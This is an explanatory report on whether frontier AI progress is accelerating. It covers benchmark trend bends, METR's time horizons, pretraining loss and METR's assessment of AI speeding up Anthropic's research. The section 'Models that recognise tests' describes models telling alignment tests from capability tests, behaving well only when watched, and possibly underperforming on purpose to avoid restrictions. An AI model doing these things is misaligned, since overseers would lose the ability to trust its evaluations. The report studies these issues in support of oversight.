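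WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. They have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, which make up most of the three measures that showed acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be narrower than it appears from the headline figures. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a bend there.

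An earlier Epoch AI study dated the change to 8 April 2024. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found 17 record ECI scores. A broken line fitted to those records rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a speed-up with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favour the broken line over a straight one, with likelihood ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. These ratios compare only the two shapes of curve, and either shape is compatible with both routes to loss of control. The study did not compare the broken line with smooth exponential growth.

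The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, but the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. The mismatch probably arises because the method required the two line segments to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden step. If reasoning models brought both a step and a steeper slope, the fitted line would have to steepen early to reach the higher level. A similar analysis of METR's time horizon puts the bend in October 2024, with a 40% speed-up.

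Bends also take a long time to detect. The two ECI slopes differ by about 7 points a year, so three months after the break the trend lines are less than 2 points apart. The 90% interval for a single strong model often extends 2 or 3 points on either side of its score. An observer in 2024 would have needed most of a year of new scores to be confident that anything had changed.

A bend in the frontier can come from a single company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026, points out that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models, which then set the records for a while. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores roughly fit this: Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Many people credit the later bend to AI's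 help with research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a similar steepening in the company's own index. But the cause could also be reinforcement learning, which sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 and may have done the same for Anthropic a year later. nostalgebraist notes that the industry frontier has not sped up twice.

The public scores up to the middle of 2026 support that last point. In a newer fit, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. From December 2025 to June 2026, the record rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of about 15 points a year. If AI-assisted research was already speeding up the whole field by then, the effect did not show in the ECI.

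### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these series, and its estimated doubling time has changed several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at 135 days. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and that November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

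| Estimate published | Period it covers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3 times |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | 135 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Current trend | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The two estimates from January 2026 differ only because METR changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend line and raised the estimated yearly growth from 10 times to 17 times. The November estimate is no faster than either January one, so this series, like the ECI, shows a speed-up that began around 2024 and no clear second one. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicted that growth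 would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly, but growth had not slowed by November.

METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that a model's time horizon is not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish a task much faster than people do. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%.

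The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. To measure a horizon of several days, METR needs tasks that take skilled people longer than that, and people to do them. The highest horizons in the November update reach 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On the older set, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes raised the result noticeably. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an 11-fold 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

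The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, such as failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which has not been tested.

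The trend also covers only some of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, where work can be checked automatically, METR found in a March 2026 note that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. Since choosing a research direction depends on judgement, the 27-hour figure is weaker evidence about AI research than it seems.

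### How a scoring rule can create a jump

AI researchers have argued about sudden jumps before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, and pointed out that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the smaller models' scores. This worried people thinking about safety, because a dangerous ability might arrive the same way.

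Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with the same probability, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
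| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct one, the improvement was gradual. A finer score can therefore warn forecasters before the all-or-nothing score moves. The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, as with the account number for a bank transfer.

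### ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Mythos Preview

The sharpest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments from the ARC Prize Foundation. At its launch in March, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Part of this rise comes from measuring progress in percentages. Scores flatten out near 0 and 100%, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model's odds of solving a puzzle multiply by the same factor every month, taking its success rate from 1% to 70% in eight months. It would score about 4% after two months, 13% after four and 37% after six. Nearly half of the gain would come in the last two months, even though the odds grew at a constant rate. A score under 1% also hides how far a model is from succeeding,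 so models may have been improving for some time before March.

The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup (the software that connects the model to the puzzle) and 100% with a different one, so the setup accounts for the last 30 points. It can't explain the first 70, because the model scored those with the standard setup, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored even higher, at 79%. Those 70 points could come from a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules or from eight months of training on similar puzzles, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Over the first three of those months, the best ECI score rose by about 4 points, its usual pace. A rise from almost nothing to 70% on a single test is therefore compatible with steady progress across many tests.

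Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in the spring of 2026, is a harder case. Some observers said it showed eight months of progress in two. At the trend rate of 14 ECI points a year, that would be a gain of about 9 points instead of a little over 2, or a jump of about 7 points above the trend. Todd reviewed the evidence soon afterwards in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell.

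The size of the model explains some of the jump. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, which was previously Anthropic's largest. If better methods had been the main cause, the Opus models should have jumped too. But according to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April and Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in May, a slower rise than the frontier's usual pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's own index and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. This is consistent with METR's argument, which was only that a jump without a change in slope doesn't fit.

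Scoring may also matter, since the most striking results were in computer hacking. An attack often needs several steps in a row to work, like the ten digits of the arithmetic answer. With eight steps, raising the reliability of each from 70% to 90% lifts the success rate from 6% to 43%. This makes the jump less useful for forecasting but no less dangerous, because defenders face attacks that succeed 43% of the time. Similarly, if Anthropic got most of the improvement from a bigger model, we should not expect another such gain two months later, but the company's safeguards still have to work on the current model.

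### Two companies publish their pretraining loss

Pretraining loss does not use a pass mark. For each token, or small piece of text, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

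In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a broken line to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. On this fit, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the roughly four years before it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

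This is the sharpest bend in any of the capability series, but there are good reasons not to treat it as a measure of general progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had almost the same loss. Their ECI scores were 126 and 153. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a similar pair, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal losses and capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of those gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, so loss alone would not have shown the acceleration of 2024.

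In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, as loss bent sharply while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, stayed on trend. In a research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesises that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a benchmark score also depends on how well a model uses long written reasoning, so the two need not move together.

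The cause of the bend is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. In that case, the flat line before 2026 is the anomaly and the steep one shows OpenAI catching up. Once the backlog is gone, the slope should drop back towards roughly its average over the whole record, a fall in loss of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. If AI-assisted research is driving the fall instead, the slope should hold or get steeper. Another year of data should provide good evidence about which explanation is right.

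The measurement is open to question. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with the earliest models. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026.

In December, Anthropic followed with its own curve, which also shows loss falling over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to relying on it to limit AI development because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica reports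 that Anthropic also argues that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and leave them free to spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

Loss also can't be compared directly between companies, because it depends on the text, the tokens and the training methods. It is more informative to compare models from the same developer. Loss is useful for early warning mainly because a company can measure it before a model is finished. OpenAI's graph included an internal model, whereas the ECI mostly covers models already available to the public.

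### Are discoveries speeding up?

A real jump in capability should leave signs outside the tests. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records of discoveries, taking January 2026 as the date when AI's influence might show. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in computer security, where the number of reported vulnerabilities rose steeply.

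| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Share of 2026 reports crediting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

Minor bugs don't explain the whole rise. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of reports rated low-severity fell from 78% (7 of 9) to 61% (22 of 36). But the rise may partly reflect companies' heavy spending on finding these flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix them. The number of discoveries depends on both ability and effort, so a jump in either can raise it.

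METR found a probable acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to quantify. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers do not necessarily mean more important results. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance.

The seven series on algorithms showed no clear acceleration. They included the speed of a chess program on fixed hardware and a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which AI had made five contributions that added little. Algorithms matter most for an abrupt jump, because better ones feed back into AI research. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling and suggested that AI companies might be keeping algorithmic discoveries secret. The few they have announced had modest overall effects. Google DeepMind's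 AlphaEvolve sped up one part of the company's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

METR's data end in August, and results from the autumn have already overturned part of its findings. One of the seven series was the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the record by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October OpenAI published an AI-discovered method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as the previous six combined. In November it released a proof that no method can lower the exponent further. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. METR had classed the list of problems that includes the hypothesis as too sparse to show a trend.

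These results make an acceleration in mathematics much harder to doubt, but they are weaker evidence of the feedback loop. The new matrix method concerns very large tables, and such a theoretical gain might not make any real training run cheaper. The companies' logs of efficiency improvements would settle the matter, but the companies don't publish them.

### Scales without a natural unit

Critics of all these trends argue that the scales have no natural unit. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a step from 130 to 140 on the ECI need not represent the same improvement as a step from 150 to 160. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight trend line into a curve. Loss has an exact mathematical definition but much the same problem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody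 had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

The objection weakens claims of gradual acceleration more than claims of a sharp bend. If progress on a scale *y* has slope *s*₁ just before some date and *s*₂ just after it, any smooth rescaling *f*(*y*) changes the slopes to *f*′(*y*) × *s*₁ and *f*′(*y*) × *s*₂. The factor *f*′(*y*) is the same on both sides of the date, so the ratio *s*₂/*s*₁ doesn't change. A sharp bend therefore remains after a change of scale, but gradual acceleration may not, because stretching the top of a scale can make steady progress look like it is accelerating. So the claim that progress about doubled its pace in 2024 is more meaningful than the claim that progress is "superexponential".

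This defence has limits. In practice, bends are estimated from averages over many months on either side, so the scale can stretch between the two periods. The scale itself can also bend, for example where one set of benchmarks replaces another.

Time horizons have a natural unit, hours of human work, but equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This correction strengthens the case for an acceleration. In METR's original estimates, the best models went from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to about 30 in October 2024, and progress then sped up above 30 minutes, where gains are harder.

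Researchers can also check whether several measures with unrelated scales bend at about the same time. In 2024 the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all bent, although they share a focus on programming and mathematics. In 2026 only loss has bent, so the evidence for a second general acceleration is weaker.

### Models that recognise tests

The other criticism is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The Decoder reported on a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI investigators to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because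 an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait.

If a model can tell alignment tests from capability tests, it could behave well in the former and still do its best in the latter. The capability trend would then be accurate, but the evidence about the model's behaviour would be worthless. A model could also deliberately underperform on capability tests, for instance to avoid restrictions, which would flatten the trend and hide a jump. But recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability, so a measured jump is more believable than a measured absence of one, provided the developer hasn't trained the model on the test itself.

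Testers have responded by making tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one attempt, a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with this tool than with Petri, the open-source testing framework on which the institute built it. This helps, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Pretraining loss is less affected by this problem, because researchers measure it from a base model's predictions on fixed text, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue tasks.

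### What a confirmed jump would mean for control

A confirmed jump would probably be weak evidence for the abrupt route, because jumps don't seem to be very rare without it. The frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and two years later people could still stop and replace the models involved. If, to use invented figures, a bend of this size had a probability of 0.9 with the abrupt route under way and 0.5 without it, the likelihood ratio would be 1.8, which would raise an even chance to 64%. Repeated bends would be much stronger evidence, especially if they came at shorter intervals, in several companies and on tests that developers had not trained for. Davidson likewise treats METR's findings at Anthropic as stronger evidence that AI will soon automate AI research than that an explosion would follow.

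A jump shortens the time available for a response. Safeguards that worked on last year's models may fail on the new one, and a test that the new model has already solved can't show how far it exceeds the older ones. Most public series cover released models, so outsiders would probably learn about a jump after the company had been using the model for some time. A jump in the scores is a reason to repeat safety tests immediately and to ask the developer for its internal measurements.

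Whether people are losing control of AI depends on how quickly they can respond to new capabilities. Computer security offers an early example. According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck, quoted by METR, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. Defenders may be fixing flaws fast enough, or attackers may not have caught up yet, since exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years. If the number of exploited vulnerabilities starts to rise as fast as the number reported, capabilities will have begun to grow faster than defenders can respond, even if every benchmark has returned to its old trend.

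## One company examined from inside: is AI already speeding up AI research?

Public scores can show that progress has sped up, but they show little about why. A company's internal records should show more, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

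### Eleven weeks with the company's data

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list from METR, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

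The public part of the argument depended most on the scores of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. A model can help with research from that day, even if the public never sees it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

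METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like a fast pace. But midway through METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down.

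### How large is the acceleration?

The main published measurement uses the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic builds it from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal and public parts, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score. Slopes within the AECI can still be compared with each other, and acceleration is measured as the slope after a chosen breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

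Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. This is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow. As Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of this spread comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, since an index that places its hardest tasks far above its medium-difficulty ones makes recent progress look fast. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, and the problem gets worse as models solve nearly everything in the older benchmarks. METR also compared average slopes over 19 months and 12 months, periods long enough that an uneven difficulty scale could considerably distort the comparison.

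The bottom of that range would mean hardly any acceleration. Most of the team still settled on a factor of about two, partly because of non-public evidence. METR said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to about 1.9 once METR added the newer, unreleased models. He argues that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in slope, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A jump followed by a steeper slope remains possible. In that version, when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos to affect research, the later slope was 1.69 times the earlier one, which would mean Anthropic's progress sped up by about two-thirds rather than doubling.

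When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 is nearer the truth. METR could not publicly settle which was right. The lower figure fits the public ECI, where frontier progress sped up in 2024 and had not sped up again by mid-2026. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which would make any later rise look larger, because a company that is catching up can double its pace without moving faster than its rivals did.

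All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marking scheme can check the answer. Work inside an AI company is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons predicted from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. This makes it risky to assume that twice as many AECI points a year means twice as much progress in research ability. Anthropic's acceleration may still be real, since a benchmark can overstate the level of ability and still get the change in pace right.

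### What METR thinks caused it

The slope might be steeper simply because Anthropic started to scale up its training runs faster. Steady growth in training compute would not explain the change, because the old slope already reflects years of it. METR had the company's figures for training compute in each area and was confident that faster growth was not the cause. As dprkay observes, METR's conclusion may apply only to the slope, and a single unusually large model could still have produced a jump.

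Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor. But staff growth also contributed to the earlier trend, so hiring explains the change only if hiring sped up too. Another researcher favoured a different explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

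Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is secret, but the interviews show one way AI could be speeding up research. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably gave this estimate little weight, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for chips. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration seems to come mainly from people working faster with AI.

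The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the company would be moving at 1.2 without it. The company is therefore moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2/1.2). The table gives this multiple for other combinations.

| Pace compared with before | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
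|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The calculation assumes that progress without AI would have continued at its old pace or faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed, in which case AI's contribution would be larger than the table shows.

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

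This reason is plausible, because a company that learned which research methods had worked for Anthropic could copy them, and a slowdown is meant partly to prevent a wider race. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. But the redactions seriously limit what outsiders can check. They can examine the benchmark trend, which gives an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, but they have to take METR's word for the evidence that narrowed that range. METR said that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

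*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, one of the main arguments against a runaway loop is weaker than it looked. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the question that matters most for what happens next. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, so even full publication might not settle the argument.

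METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The division matters for an abrupt capability jump because safety work has to keep up with faster progress, and nobody outside the company can now say whether it is.

One remedy would be to show the full version to someone with legal powers and a duty of secrecy. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

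### A new steady pace, or a loop?

The data so far fit two explanations of a doubled pace about equally well. Anthropic may have moved once to a faster pace that it will now hold, or each model may be speeding up work on the next, so that the pace keeps rising, as it does in the feedback model when *k* is positive.

Suppose, for example, that the AECI has risen at a steady 29 points a year since October 2025. Or suppose its slope rose steadily from 22 points a year in October 2025 to 36 in October 2026 and will keep rising at that rate. Both paths gain 29 points in the first year and are never more than 1.75 points apart during it, which is less than the usual error in a single model's score. After October 2026, the gap widens. The table also includes a return to the old slope, which we would expect if the extra speed came from a temporary source.

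| Points gained since October 2026, by | Back to 15 a year | Steady 29 a year | Slope keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| April 2027 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 19.8 |
| July 2027 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| October 2027 | 15 | 29 | 43 |

By April 2027, the scores should show whether the pace has fallen back. Telling a steady pace from a rising one will take longer because nobody knows the current slope exactly. METR's interval runs from about 23 to 43 points a year, so a gain of 20 points by April could still come from a steady pace. An answer is more realistic in the second half of 2027, and even then a gradual rise could partly reflect the scale of the index. A weaker loop than the one in the example would take even longer to detect, while a much stronger one might be obvious by the spring but would leave less time to respond.

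The rise may be a one-time event. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got its speed-up from reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because they were not yet good enough to help much. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's slope should now stay constant, as OpenAI's did. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much training compute that its share may be impossible to double again, in which case the slope could even fall.

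METR's account is more complicated because it needs one set of causes to start the bend and another to sustain it. That counts against it only slightly, since the early gains from reinforcement learning may well have been fading just as AI agents became useful, and METR saw evidence on this question that nostalgebraist did not. dprkay suggests that progress may instead have run at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently. That would be an early sign of a loop, but dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and the whole pattern might be noise.

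AI could also have caused the faster pace without creating a runaway loop, if it has sped up only a fixed part of the research. So even if METR were proved right about the 80%, we still wouldn't know which future to expect.

Comparing OpenAI's progress with Anthropic's could help explain the acceleration sooner than the trend line can. OpenAI's researchers also use strong internal models, so if AI is driving the acceleration, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time. If only Anthropic's progress has changed, catching up is the more likely explanation. The scores of models released in the first half of 2027 should give a first indication.

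Another test is to compare Anthropic's model families. dprkay finds that scores for the company's smaller, non-Mythos models are rising by 34.8 points a year, while scores for Mythos models are rising by 27 to 29. The smaller models started lower, but at these rates they will soon catch up. If they are improving quickly because they learn from Mythos's output, their scores should level off at that point. If research as a whole is accelerating, Mythos scores should start rising faster instead.

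Neither test directly shows what AI contributes, but an experiment would. Anthropic could give some research teams its newest internal model, restrict similar teams to one from six months earlier, and compare how many useful improvements each group finds over a quarter. Repeating this with each generation of models would also show whether AI's contribution was growing, which is the point in dispute. The experiment would slow some teams down, but Anthropic has already called for a slower pace, so it should find this easier to accept than most companies would. A second METR assessment in the spring of 2027, using the same internal series and methods, would take fewer resources and be nearly as informative.

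### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

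In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and recommended that Anthropic report more indicators that would give early warning.

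Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. Brinsa reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was a factor just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

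That criticism seems fair. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own analysts did. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the main assessment. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed their early-warning threshold already.

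Anthropic later came closer to saying that it had met the threshold, but did not say so. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In the filing for its share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

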